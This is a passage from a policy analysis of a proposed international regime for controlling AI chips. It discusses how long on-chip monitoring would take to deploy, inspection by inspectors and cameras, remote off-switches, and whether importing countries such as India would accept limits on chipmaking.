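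Ansari cites an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in spring 2026, the chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034, close to the earliest date when China might print 7 nm chips in volume on its own machines. Scher and colleagues would start before this technology is ready, using inspectors and cameras to watch the chips and requiring operators to switch off any that inspectors could not check. They think engineers might be able to add monitoring to existing chips within one to two years of starting, provided officials already knew where the chips were. Starting with inspectors is feasible, but it is least suited to military sites, where governments are most reluctant to admit foreigners.

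### Would importers accept it?

Most countries would join as importers. They could buy chips and run approved AI systems, but could build advanced fabs only if the United States and China both agreed to let them have the machines. If they also followed Barnett's advice to rent computing power, they would depend on the form of access that a supplier can cut off fastest.

Scher and colleagues say that the council's membership reflects where power over AI lies today and could expand. They expect other governments to join once they understand the danger, and propose security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards for joining. They concede that different inspection rules for different sites might look unfair. Ansari objects that remote off-switches would give whoever held them leverage that many states would find unacceptable. One answer is to require several governments to agree before anyone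 uses the switch, but no one has designed such a system in detail.

The proposal does treat importers better than the 1925 arms convention or the Diffusion Rule did in one important respect. The leading powers would have to stop their own most advanced training and open their data centres to inspectors, whereas earlier suppliers restricted others and kept their own programmes. An importer with no plans to make chips would therefore give up fairly little, if the council let it buy enough chips for approved uses. A country with chipmaking ambitions, such as India, would give up much more, possibly for decades, while the United States and China kept their fabs. Such countries would accept the draft more readily if they had a vote on machine exports, but each added vote would also make it easier for a member to block a decision to refuse machines to a friendly country.
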